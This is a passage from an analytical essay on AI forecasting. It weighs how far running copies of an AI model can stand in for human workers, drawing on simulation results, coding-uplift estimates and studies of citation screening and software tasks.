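This assumption also affects Tadepalli's main result. Tadepalli examines whether AI research could keep accelerating without more computers or people, which requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. That happened in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as a probability. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. Missing skills may therefore matter less than the computing power needed to run copies, provided that longer horizons bring every kind of research task within reach. The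 efficiency estimates are also uncertain. The main one implies that the amount of AI work the same computers can do multiplies by about 2.5 each year, but published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten.

A simpler approach is to measure how much AI speeds up the people who already use it, which the AI Futures Project calls "coding uplift". This measure reflects missing skills, because copies that can't do an essential part of the work don't speed up the team much. If a company can run a thousand copies for every engineer and its engineers work only twice as fast, those copies aren't doing the work of a thousand engineers.

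In August, Kokotajlo estimated that coding uplift was twofold. He expected the excess over 1 to double every five months and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of May 2028. But current uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speedup in April, while METR found a 1.04- to 1.2-fold speedup in a study and warned that the participants were probably people who expected less help from AI. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 would delay the date by about a year.

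### Where is the count already close?

Counting copies as workers is closest to accurate for short, separate tasks that software can check, such as sets of mathematics problems and many well-specified programming tasks with good tests. On these tasks, a copy may even be worth several workers because it is faster.

Counting copies as workers would also be accurate for some tasks within larger jobs. In the Cochrane study, screening citations and extracting data were well within the model's abilities. An organisation with a large backlog of papers to screen could reasonably count copies as screeners if it checked a sample of their work. It could not count them as reviewers, because a reviewer also has to obtain missing data and take responsibility for the conclusions.

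In ordinary software work, whether a copy can be counted as a worker depends on how long the assignment is and how much the copy has to find out for itself. According to Naam's figures, copies are reliable substitutes only on tasks that take an expert minutes. A manager who can divide a project into such tasks can use a great many copies. But people still have to divide up the project, resolve contradictions and decide whether the result is any good, and each manager can do only so much of this work.

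The count is much further off for work with an unclear goal, a long chain of dependent decisions or a need to learn on the job. Running a business has all three. It may also be far off for work that depends on reading unusual instruments or operating unfamiliar phone apps.

A single date for all work is the date for the slowest skill in the slowest occupation, so it is of little use for predicting the rest. An employer who waits for it might ignore capable AI screeners for twenty years. An employer who instead applies the date for programming to other work could dismiss an accounts department that is still needed to notice missing receipts.
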